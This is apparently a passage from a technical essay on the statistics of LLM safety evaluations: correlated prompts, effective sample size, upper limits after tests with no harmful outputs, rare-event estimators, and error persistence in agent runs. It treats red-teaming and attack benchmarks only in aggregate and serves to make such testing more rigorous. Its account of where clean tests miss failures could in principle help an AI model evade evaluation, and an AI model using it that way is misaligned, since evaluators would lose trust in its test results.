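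Another option is to model correlation as a function of distance, as researchers do in spatial statistics, because soil samples taken a metre apart tend to be more alike than those taken a kilometre apart. One such function is exp(−d/L), where d is the distance and L controls how quickly the correlation fades. For prompts, d could measure how much two texts differ. Each pair then gets its own entry in the matrix, and the formula for n_eff stays the same.

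Text similarity is not itself a correlation between outcomes, so the function relating the two has to be estimated from the results. Using the similarity of 0.18 that Kaur found among test prompts as the correlation for every pair of 520 prompts would give an n_eff of 5.5. That would be far too low if most of the similarity comes from common words and a shared format that have little effect on whether a model refuses.

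In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) group similar prompts and use the test results to help decide how many groups there are. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and can divide the prompts into any number of groups by similarity. For each number of groups, the researchers calculate how well the data fit the assumption that all prompts in a group have the same probability of success. They then average over the possible numbers of groups, giving more weight to those that fit better. They report that, on four sets of attacks against two small models, counting every prompt separately overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

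Those factors compare the number of prompts with the number of groups, so they are not ratios of variances. The method also gives each group equal weight, which changes the quantity being estimated, as deduplication does. For one set of attacks, the success rate fell from 31% to 26% against the model Mamba and rose from 21% to 24% against Pythia, which reduced the difference between the models from 10 percentage points to 2.

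The intervals also narrowed. Mamba's went from 22–40% to 24–28%, although correcting for dependence should normally widen an interval. This is probably because the model treats the groups as fixed. Its interval covers uncertainty about each group's success rate and the number of groups, but not the chance that a new test would contain different kinds of attack. It is therefore closer to an interval for the fixed-prompt rate and doesn't support claims about new attacks.

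On the same set of attacks, one of the two automatic groupings predicted held-out results better than groups based on human labels. Llewellyn and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid groups can be a poor choice when the boundaries are unclear. A distance function avoids rigid boundaries, but testers need enough results to estimate how correlation changes with distance. When they know which template or request produced each prompt, grouping by that source is usually the better starting point.

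### Similar text with different outcomes

The main objection to all these corrections is that similar prompts may not get similar results. A small change in wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, and attackers look for such changes. Two prompts that differ by three words may therefore provide nearly independent evidence.

Some studies find that grouping items by source changes little. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how sensitive language-model judges are to the wording of their instructions. Many of its items share a source. For example, its 250 relevance items come from 50 topics, and its 250 factuality items come from 125 records. Resampling whole sources instead of single items changed none of its conclusions.

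This check is easy to get wrong. For two of the four tasks, a script ignored the field that records each item's source, so the intervals labeled as grouped by source were actually grouped by item.

CuRSE-Bench also found little change. Its main result, a gap in scores on culture-specific prompts, was 0.82 across single prompts and 0.80 across 1,410 groups. But an average can stay the same however strongly the results are correlated, so this similarity doesn't show that the prompts are independent. The grouped 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.86 is stronger evidence for the gap because it is far from zero. The paper also reports a slightly larger effect at the group level when measured in standard deviations, but this would probably happen anyway, because averaging seven or eight prompts per group reduces the standard deviation.

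Both studies measure differences between conditions, so anything that affects both conditions equally cancels out. The results support the studies' conclusions but provide little information about a harmful-output rate.

Testers can decide how to count near-duplicates in their own test by estimating ρ_F. Let ȳᵢ be the share of harmful responses to prompt i and ȳ the overall share. The estimate is the average of (ȳᵢ − ȳ)(ȳⱼ − ȳ) over all pairs of different prompts i and j in the same family, divided by ȳ(1 − ȳ). Randomness in the responses adds no bias as long as the two prompts' responses are sampled separately.

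Suppose the 13 failing prompts in the running example belong to four of the 40 families, with 33, 27, 22 and 18 harmful responses. The estimate of ρ_F is then 0.16, and the spread of the family averages gives a standard error of 0.99 percentage points. If each failing prompt instead belongs to a different family, the estimate is about −0.02 and the standard error is 0.50 points. The prompts could be equally similar in both cases, so measuring text similarity would not reveal the difference.

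Testers can check whether such a pattern could be chance by shuffling the prompts between families many times and recalculating ρ_F each time. Random shuffling would spread 13 failing prompts over 11 or 12 of the 40 families on average, so finding them in only four is strong evidence of correlation.

If the families are unknown, testers can sort all pairs of prompts by text similarity and calculate the average product of their deviations from the test's average separately for very similar, moderately similar and dissimilar pairs. The results show how quickly correlation falls as prompts become less similar, which testers need to know to set a distance function. But these deviations add up to zero, as they did for autocorrelations, so the method shows only how much more alike the results are for similar prompts than for the average pair. It misses any weakness that all the prompts share.

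### DiagnosticIQ

The correction for near-duplicate prompts can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance, started with 118 rules written by engineers, which link sensor readings to possible repairs. A program turned these rules into 5,180 multiple-choice questions of one type, about 44 per rule. Across 30 models, the paper reports an average correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, barely more than the number of rules.

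Other results from De Silva and colleagues suggest a much lower correlation. The models answered about 61% of questions correctly on average, so a single score has a variance of about 0.24. If the correlation were 0.896, the standard deviation of accuracy across rules would be about 0.46. The reported value is 0.222, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 and an n_eff of about 540. De Silva and colleagues also calculated intervals directly from the rule averages. These were 3.2 times as wide as the intervals for independent questions, which implies an n_eff of about 500.

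The 0.896 is probably the reliability of a rule's average accuracy, the share of the variation between those averages that comes from real differences between rules. Averaging 44 questions removes most of the random noise, so this share can be close to 0.9 even if the correlation between single questions is only 0.2. The design effect is calculated from that single-question correlation instead.

Even an n_eff of 500 is only a tenth of the number of questions. De Silva and colleagues compared the top two models and got a p-value of 0.15 when they treated questions as independent and 0.51 when they used rule averages, so the test provides little evidence about which model is better.

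The benchmark also includes closer duplicates. In a harder version with up to ten answer options, De Silva and colleagues changed the wording and the order of the options while keeping the meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59.7% of the original questions correctly and 58.4% of the altered ones, and got both versions right 51.5% of the time. If the results were independent, that last figure would have been 34.9%. The difference, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, gives a correlation of 0.69. The same calculation gives between 0.53 and 0.65 for six other leading models.

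Two wordings of one question are therefore much more strongly correlated than two different questions from the same rule, though the comparison is rough because the numbers come from different versions of the benchmark. Treating two wordings as independent would count much of the same information twice. The 44 questions from a rule differ enough that treating them all as copies would discard most of their information.

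## What changes when harmful outputs are rare?

Prompt averages, cluster-robust errors and estimates of ρ all measure how harmful responses cluster in particular prompts or families, so they need some harmful responses. A test of a well-trained model may produce very few, or none. Suppose the testers repeat the 200-prompt test on a safer model, and the judge labels none of the 5,000 responses harmful. The observed rate is zero, and so is the usual standard error, √(0 × 1/5,000). The 95% interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though the test can't rule out that the model sometimes gives harmful responses.

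Bowyer and colleagues show intervals of zero width on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. Symmetric intervals also go wrong when a test has one to three failures, because the lower end of a 95% interval is then negative in all but tiny tests.

### Exact limits and the rule of three

The usual remedy is the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It needs no standard error. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 5% chance of occurring. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller.

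For a test with no failures, the calculation takes one line. If the true rate is π, then n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, sets this equal to α and solves for the upper limit:

π = 1 − α^(1/n)

With α = 0.05 and n = 5,000, the limit is 0.06%. Because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3 and ln(1 − π) is close to −π for small π, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/n, or 0.07% for the clean test. For no failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur gives a one-sided limit of 0.57%, or one in 174.

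Drug companies use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. If a test of 100 responses produces no failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, but this is not evidence that the rate is close to 3%.

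Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones, but the choice makes almost no difference when a test finds no harmful outputs. A Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5,001), again 0.06%. The two-sided Wilson limit is 0.077%, slightly higher than the exact 0.074%.

All these formulas assume that every response has the same probability of being harmful, but the limit on the fixed-prompt rate holds even when prompts differ. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of a clean test is the product of the 200 values of (1 − pᵢ)²⁵, which is never larger than (1 − p̄)⁵⁰⁰⁰, where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. An average above 0.06% would therefore produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so 0.06% is a valid limit for these 200 prompts.

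The limit applies only to the average harmful-output rate across the prompts. Any single prompt with 25 clean responses could still produce harmful outputs up to 11% of the time, by the same formula with n = 25.

### Why a clean test cannot show ρ

Any limit on the harmful-output rate across the population of prompts depends on ρ. When harmful outputs are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second response to a prompt is harmful, given that the first one was. If no response in the test was harmful, the testers can't estimate this chance from their data, because it can only be measured on prompts that have produced a harmful response.

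The formulas break down for the same reason. Every prompt average is zero, so the mean squares MSB and MSW are both zero and the estimate of ρ is 0/0. The cluster-robust standard error is also zero. Every bootstrap sample consists of 200 clean prompts, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Kott points out in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* that the usual formula for the effective sample size, p(1 − p) divided by the estimated variance, works only if both quantities are positive.

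Fitting a beta-binomial model doesn't help when a test finds no harmful outputs. The best-fitting rate is p = 0, and at that rate a test would never find any, whatever the correlation ρ, so every value of ρ fits the data equally well. The standard error is zero because the test found no failures, and it doesn't indicate how precise the estimate is.

ρ is also hard to estimate from only a few failures. With one failure in the 200-prompt test, the analysis of variance always estimates ρ as zero, because there is no second failure to pair with the first. With two failures, the estimate is 0.04 if they come from the same prompt and about zero if they don't.

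### Three upper limits from one clean test

Testers therefore have to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an earlier test of a similar model. If they use 0.3, the design effect is 8.2 and n_eff is 610, as before. Replacing n with 610 in the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.49%, eight times the limit for independent responses.

The beta-binomial model gives a different answer. With ρ = 0.3, its parameters a and b add up to 2.33. The formula used for AIRBench gives the probability that all 25 responses to a prompt are clean, which can be written as

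P₀ = Πⱼ [1 − a/(a + b + j)]

with j running from 0 to 24. When a is very small, the logarithm of each factor is close to −a/(a + b + j). Since a = p(a + b),

ln P₀ ≈ −p × Σⱼ (a + b)/(a + b + j) = −p × (1 + 0.70 + 0.54 + … + 0.09) = −6.23p

If the responses were independent, each of the 25 terms in the bracket would be 1. Under the beta-binomial model, later terms shrink because a prompt that has already given several clean responses is probably safe, so another clean response is likely.

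The 200 prompts are separate draws from the population, so the probability of a clean test is exp(−200 × 6.23p), or exp(−1,247p). This equals 5% when p is 0.24%.

For ruling out a high rate, the clean test is thus equivalent to 1,247 independent responses, about twice its n_eff of 610. The two numbers differ because the variance of the average depends on how often two responses to the same prompt are both harmful, while the chance of a clean test depends only on whether each prompt fails at all. A prompt that fails 20 times out of 25 adds a great deal to the variance, but a single failure is enough to prevent a clean test. An n_eff that matches the variance therefore need not match the chance of seeing no harmful responses. If the true rate in a beta-binomial population were 0.49%, a clean test would occur only about 0.2% of the time, far less than the intended 5%.

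Even ρ and p together don't determine the chance of a clean test. One population with ρ = 0.3 consists of weak prompts that fail about 30% of the time and safe ones that never fail. Nearly every weak prompt in the test would then fail within 25 responses, and the upper limit for p is 0.45%. In another population with the same ρ, a very small fraction of prompts always fail and the rest all have the same tiny probability of failing, which gives an upper limit of 0.08%. These are the highest and lowest limits possible with ρ = 0.3, and the beta-binomial figure of 0.24% lies between them. AIRBench supports the beta shape only partly, because that shape predicted the number of failing prompts well for Qwen but not for Gemma.

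The testers can also calculate an upper limit without knowing ρ by treating each prompt as a single observation, which fails if any of its 25 responses is harmful. None of the 200 prompts failed, so the upper limit for the share of failing prompts in the population is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%.

This 1.5% is an upper limit for the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output in 25 responses. That share can't be smaller than p, the proportion of all responses that are harmful, because a prompt is at least as likely to fail somewhere in 25 responses as on its first. The 1.5% is therefore also an upper limit for p, whatever the value of ρ. If ρ is below 1, the true limit for p is lower.

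### How much a clean test should reassure

Correlation between responses makes an unsafe model more likely to pass a test. Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs across the prompt population is 0.1%. A test of 5,000 independent responses would find no failures only 0.7% of the time. If the test instead used 25 responses to each of 200 prompts, with a beta-binomial ρ of 0.3, the chance of finding no failures would rise to 29%. With ρ = 1, it would be 82%.

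A clean test of fixed size becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur measures this by comparing two hypotheses, one with a given harm rate and one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean test under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, shows how far the result should shift the odds between them. With 520 independent prompts, a clean test shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when the given rate is 1%, 1.3 when it is 0.1%, and 1.03 when it is 0.01%.

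When harmful outputs are rare, a single failure can be stronger evidence than a test with no failures. Kaur finds that, for 520 prompts, this is true only when the harmful-output rate is below 0.13%.

These calculations assume independent trials. In the 200-prompt test, 5,000 clean responses would shift the odds toward a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of 12 if they were independent, but by a factor of only 1.9 with a beta-binomial ρ of 0.3.

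### Should n_eff go into an exact formula?

Survey statisticians have used effective sample sizes in exact intervals for decades. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, noted that binomial intervals don't apply to surveys with clustered samples, so analysts were using normal approximations even when very few people had the condition of interest. They proposed a simple modification of the binomial interval. In limited simulations, it contained the true value more reliably than intervals based on the normal distribution, the log-odds or a Poisson approximation. They applied it to HIV infection and cocaine use.

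The method in *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) first divides p(1 − p) by the estimated variance to get n_eff. It then multiplies n_eff by the squared ratio of two t-distribution multipliers, one for n − 1 degrees of freedom and one for the number of groups minus the number of strata, which lowers n_eff when there are few groups to estimate the variance from. Finally, it puts the adjusted n_eff and the matching number of events, n_eff × p, into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

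For the earlier test with 100 harmful responses from 13 prompts, the variance gives an n_eff of about 603, which the adjustment lowers to 596. The corresponding effective number of harmful responses is 11.9, and the interval runs from 1.0% to 3.5%, compared with 0.9% to 3.1% for the symmetric interval.

The US National Center for Health Statistics adopted the method in 2017 in its rules for deciding which percentages to publish, and CDC's *Health, United States* describes it as performing well for proportions near zero and as generally conservative. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* concerns a New Zealand gambling survey in which 1.3% of people were problem gamblers and 0.5% were pathological gamblers. The survey's analysts, however, weren't sure that Graubard and Korn's simulation results would apply to it, because it had small clusters and very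 unequal weights, unlike the simulated surveys. The same doubt applies to safety tests, which also differ from the simulated surveys.

Kaur rejects using n_eff in the Clopper–Pearson interval for safety tests. The interval assumes a whole number of independent trials, but n_eff is usually fractional and does not count such trials. The design effect describes only the variance, so using it to calculate binomial probabilities is a rough approximation. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts and a second interval that accounts for the correlation. The second could come from a beta-binomial model or from generalized estimating equations, which fit an average rate and typically use a cluster-robust standard error.

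The objection about fractions is the weaker one, because the Clopper–Pearson limits are quantiles of a beta distribution, which accepts fractional parameters. The formula therefore still gives sensible limits, but the interval loses its guarantee of at least 95% coverage, so calling it "exact" is misleading.

Kaur is right that matching the variance is not enough, as the gap between 0.49% and 0.24% shows. For a clean test, though, the error is on the safe side if ρ is correct. Let X be the number of harmful responses among the m responses to a randomly drawn prompt. For any count,

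P(X > 0) ≥ E[X]² / E[X²]

Here E[X] = mp, and when p is small, E[X²] is about mp times the design effect. The probability that a prompt fails at least once is therefore at least about mp divided by the design effect. Over J prompts, the probability of observing no failures is at most about exp(−n_eff × p), which is the probability that the exact formula uses. So the limit from n_eff is, if anything, too high, however the failure probabilities are distributed. With ρ = 0.3, the limit is 0.49%, compared with 0.45% for the least favourable population.

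The official rule for zero events is a bigger problem because it assumes independence when that assumption can't be checked from the data. Under *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), the effective sample size is undefined when there are no events, so analysts must use the actual sample size.

Ward's examples come from a 2014 survey of visits to doctors' offices. Among 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none was by a patient with congestive heart failure, and the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 0.98%. Among 440 visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over, about 3.9% were by such patients, and the n_eff was only 119, which is a design effect of 3.7. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be about 3.6%. Parker and colleagues require a statistician to review any estimate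 based on zero events before publication, but the review doesn't change the interval.

The official rule would give the limit for 5,000 independent responses when applied to the clean safety test. Of Kaur's alternatives, generalized estimating equations can't produce a useful standard error without any failures, and the beta-binomial model needs a value of ρ from outside the test. Kaur's reporting template lets testers enter an upper bound on ρ when they have no estimate, which is the only option that works for a clean test. Once the testers have chosen a ρ, the n_eff limit is wider and safer than the beta-binomial limit, which depends on the assumed shape.

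### The Claude 2 model card

Published results often omit information a reader would need for either method. Kaur noted, for example, that Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports how many prompts were flagged (4 of 328) but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was worse than the refusal, the missing number of such responses is between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the 1,640. If there were 4, each came from a different prompt and the responses look independent, which gives a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.62%. If there were 20, every response to the four flagged prompts failed, so ρ is 1 and the interval is the one for prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%. The two intervals overlap, but their upper ends differ by a factor of five.

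Kaur found some evidence about the correlation. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it. That suggests a high ρ, but a single prompt can't establish it.

In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both an exact number of failures and an exact total. None of the nine reported how strongly responses to the same prompt were correlated.

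### Failures the test never samples

Suppose one prompt in 200 always produces a harmful response and the others never do, so the prompt-population rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 200 prompts will include none of the prompts that produce harmful responses 37% of the time. When that happens, the testers will see no harmful responses, no matter how many times they repeat each prompt.

In all of those clean tests, the limits of 0.06%, 0.24% and 0.49% are too low. Each should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but each is wrong at least 37% of the time. Cluster-robust standard errors and the bootstrap also fail. The true ρ is 1, but no analysis of the clean responses could have revealed that. Only the 1.5% limit holds, because it allows for the possibility that repeating a prompt adds no information.

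If some prompts are rewordings of the same request, even an upper limit of 1.5% may be too low. Suppose the 200 prompts are five wordings each of 40 requests, and each request fails either in every wording or in none. The test then contains 40 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%.

Selecting prompts after seeing the results also invalidates the limits. In the AIRBench study, Broadwater and Broadwater found 4,923 prompts for which Qwen had no failures in five responses. The rule of three would put the failure rate for this group below 0.012%, but 790 of the prompts failed at least once in the longer run, so the group's actual rate in that run was at least 0.107%.

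No value of ρ accounts for prompts that the testers could not have drawn. Kaur shows that a test that finds no harmful outputs sets no upper limit on their rate in real use unless a separate argument connects the test's prompts to those that users send. A new way of disguising requests, discovered after the test, could quickly break that connection.

### Reporting limits over a range of ρ

Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so they should calculate the limit for several values of ρ. The table gives one-sided 95% limits for the prompt-population rate when there are no failures in 25 responses to each of 200 randomly drawn prompts. The last column shows how far the limit can vary between populations with the same ρ.

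| Assumed ρ | Beta-binomial | n_eff in the exact formula | Any population with this ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.07% to 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 0.49% | 0.08% to 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0.12% to 0.75% |
| 0.7 | 0.63% | 1.06% | 0.18% to 1.05% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The best source for a plausible range of ρ is an earlier test that found failures and used similar prompts, the same judge and the same temperature. The beta-binomial fits to AIRBench gave 0.48 and 0.63 for harmful responses, so values of 0.3 to 0.7 seem a reasonable starting point, and 0.1 would need a specific justification. A safer model may have a different ρ from its predecessor. It will be lower if training has removed the consistent failures and left only occasional ones, and higher if one unusual kind of request still produces a harmful response every time.

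A Bayesian model can average over ρ instead, but the result then depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the testers use the beta-binomial model and treat all values of p and ρ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After the clean test, the upper limit for p is about 0.9%, and the average value of ρ rises from 0.5 to about 0.7. It rises because high rates are plausible under the uniform prior, and a high rate is compatible with a clean test only if failures are concentrated in a few prompts. The test itself produced no failures that could show clustering. With a prior that favoured low rates, ρ would rise less and the upper limit for p would be lower.

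A short statement is enough to report a result with no harmful responses: "We found no harmful responses in 5,000, with 25 responses to each of 200 prompts. The 95% upper limit is 0.06% for these prompts. For the population they were drawn from, it is 0.24% if ρ is 0.3, 0.63% if ρ is 0.7, and 1.5% if we assume nothing about ρ." Evaluators should also note that the 0.24% and 0.63% limits come from a beta-binomial model.

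## When do model outputs really form a chain?

Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion independent responses without a failure. Some estimators instead use a Markov chain to search for rare outputs, so their neighbouring draws are correlated. Earlier events can also affect later ones in conversations, long agent runs and deployment logs.

### Estimators that build a chain

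*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a small model picks a particular next token when its input is random text. The model always picks the token with the highest score, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

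Their solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each draw to correct for this. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, a chain moves through possible inputs, spending more time on those that give the target token a high score, M. Each step proposes a new token at one position in the input, and the change is accepted or rejected. The inputs are only 21 to 34 tokens long, and consecutive draws differ by at most one token.

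The chain visits each input in proportion to its original probability times exp(M/T), where T controls how strongly the chain favours high scores. Each draw therefore gets the weight w = exp(−M/T), and the estimated probability is

p̂ = Σⱼ wⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if the model picks the target token and 0 if not. The autocorrelation that matters is that of zⱼ = wⱼ(yⱼ − p̂)/w̄, where w̄ is the average weight. The squared standard error is about Var(z) × τ/n, with τ calculated for z. The autocorrelation time of the inputs or their scores could be quite different.

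Wu and Hilton ran 32 separate chains for each token, discarding the first 1,024 steps of each and keeping the next 2,048. They report no autocorrelation times, but because the chains are separate, summing z within each chain and measuring the spread of the 32 totals gives a simpler error estimate that accounts for any correlation within a chain.

If no chain finds an input that produces the target token, both error estimates are zero, as in a clean test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest tokens, both with the Markov chain method and with Wu and Hilton's other importance sampler.

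The zeros also affect how the methods rank. Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. After this adjustment, importance sampling beat a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the extrapolation method and scored the raw estimates, and extrapolation came out well ahead. Wu and Hilton's adjustment would be impossible in practice because it requires the probabilities that testers are trying to estimate.

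Parulekar and Liu's own method is multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its token scores. The program ranks the sets by how close the target token is to having the highest score and keeps the top 40%. It copies those until there are 2,000 again, then moves each one through 900 Markov chain steps that keep it at or above the cutoff. Each round, or level, multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

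Right after copying, only 800 of the 2,000 points are distinct. Parulekar and Liu measured autocorrelation times of about 9 to 13 steps in selected runs, so 900 steps should be ample for the copies to become independent. If the points at each level were independent, the relative variance of the final estimate would be about 23 × 0.6/(0.4 × 2,000), or 0.017, for a relative standard error of 13%.

Repeated runs agreed closely, with a typical spread of at most 26% in any setting. But the estimates missed the true probabilities by far more, and these errors varied between tokens by factors of about 5 to more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors.

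Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the chain's target distribution, which they fitted to ordinary activations. For 12 tokens in the hardest setting, they varied how much probability this distribution gives to extreme values. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one under the default and none under a distribution with heavier tails. Autocorrelation time measures only how quickly the chain explores its target, so a short one does not rule out errors like this in the target itself.

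The true probabilities are also uncertain, because Wu and Hilton estimated them from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, built a chain of model outputs. Their program cuts a model's story at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version. Successive stories therefore share an opening, and are identical when the new version is rejected. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, looking for unusually hard-to-read text. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found that the method produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this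 to the method's small changes, which rarely reach isolated groups of rare outputs.

In all three methods, the correlation comes from the sampler.

### Weights without autocorrelation

Importance sampling can also use independent draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample responses from a model altered to give harmful answers more often. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The draws have no autocorrelation, so τ = 1, but unequal weights can still reduce the effective sample size.

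If independent scores have the same variance σ² and their weights are unrelated to them, the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the weighted one is equivalent to

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

independent scores. Suppose 450 of 500 responses have weight 0.1 and the other 50 have weight 9.1. The weights add up to 500 and their squares to 4,145, so n_eff is 250,000/4,145, or about 60. Most of the estimate depends on 50 responses.

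This number should not go into the formula for the standard error of a rare harmful-output rate, because the weights and the harm labels are related by design. The number is never greater than n. It equals n for plain sampling, where every weight is 1, even if no response is harmful. It also equals n for the ideal sampler, which draws only harmful responses, each in proportion to its original probability, and estimates the rate with no error.

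Angell and colleagues' main result shows that the two kinds of effective sample size can be very different. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. If we treat that reduction as a ratio of variances, 500 weighted responses are as precise as 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, although the weight formula would give an effective sample size of at most 500.

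The saving is harder to verify for the rarest outputs. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 plain responses per request as their reference, which should contain one harmful response on average at a rate of 10⁻⁴. They also excluded requests whose reference estimate was zero, which at this rate would remove 37% of requests and raise the average reference estimate for the rest to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The result is convincing for more common failures, but at 10⁻⁴ it supports only a rough order of magnitude.

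Long outputs make the weights less stable, because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 0.1. The weight formula then gives an n_eff of about n × exp(−0.01L) for responses of L tokens. With 500 responses, n_eff is about 184 at 100 tokens and only 3 at 500 tokens. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations, where the weights would also multiply over turns.

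Yang and colleagues train the altered model to produce the rare event, and use the weights' effective sample size to control how far it may move from the original. In one of their tests, on events with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

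A high effective sample size doesn't show that the sampler has found every way the event can happen. If harmful responses come in two equally likely kinds and the altered model almost never produces the second, the weights may look stable while the estimate is half the true rate. Most runs will contain no responses of the second kind, though occasionally one will appear with an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. Effective sample size is misleading in the same way when a Markov chain has missed part of its target.

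Wu and Hilton's chain produces draws that are autocorrelated and unequally weighted, and both properties reduce the information in the sample. Correcting for only one would leave out part of the error.

### Conversations and agent runs

In a conversation, the model reads its earlier responses before writing the next one, so one failure can lead to another. The same applies to an AI agent, which may take hundreds of steps on a task.

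Suppose safe and harmful responses form a two-state chain, in which a response has a 0.4% chance of being harmful after a safe response and an 80.4% chance after a harmful one. In the long run, 2% of responses are harmful. The lag-1 correlation of a two-state chain is the difference between the two chances, here 0.8, so the correlation at lag k is 0.8ᵏ and τ = 1.8/0.2 = 9. A single conversation of 5,000 turns would have an n_eff of about 556.

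Real conversations are much shorter, and each starts without a harmful response in its history. The chance that turn t is harmful is 2% × (1 − 0.8ᵗ), which rises from 0.4% on the first turn to almost 2% on the 25th. The sequence is therefore not stationary, and the average rate depends on conversation length.

| Turns | Average harmful-output rate | Conversations with any harmful response | Same, if turns were independent |
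|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.92% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 1.68% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 100 | 1.92% | 33.0% | 85.6% |

The last column uses the same average rate for each length but assumes that turns don't affect each other. Persistence puts the same number of harmful responses into fewer conversations. Discarding the early turns as burn-in, as users of Markov chain Monte Carlo would, would bias the result here because every user starts at the first turn.

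It is safer to treat each conversation, rather than each response, as the unit of analysis. If testers run 200 conversations of 25 turns, they can average the labels within each conversation and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. This works for any pattern of dependence between turns, including one that changes as the conversation gets longer. In the example, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.18 if all 5,000 responses were independent, and n_eff is about 700. If the testers want a rate for other prompts, conversations that start from the same prompt still form a group.

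The available measurements of how errors persist concern mistakes in tasks, so they can't be used directly as correlations between harmful responses. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that after an agent departs from the usual route to a solution, its next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. In a stationary two-state chain, this would give a lag-1 correlation of 0.227 and a τ of 1.59. But recovery becomes less likely the further an agent strays, so a two-state chain probably understates the dependence.

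*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 agent runs that contained a mistake. The agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of them, and it kept acting without correcting the error in 72.6%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found even stronger persistence, as accuracy per step never recovered after the first error.

These figures don't prove that the first mistake caused the later ones, because hard tasks produce more mistakes of every kind. Similarly, weak prompts produce more harmful responses without any response affecting another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with a published method for predicting which runs will fail. The method's score came from comparing runs of different tasks, and early in a run it barely distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task.

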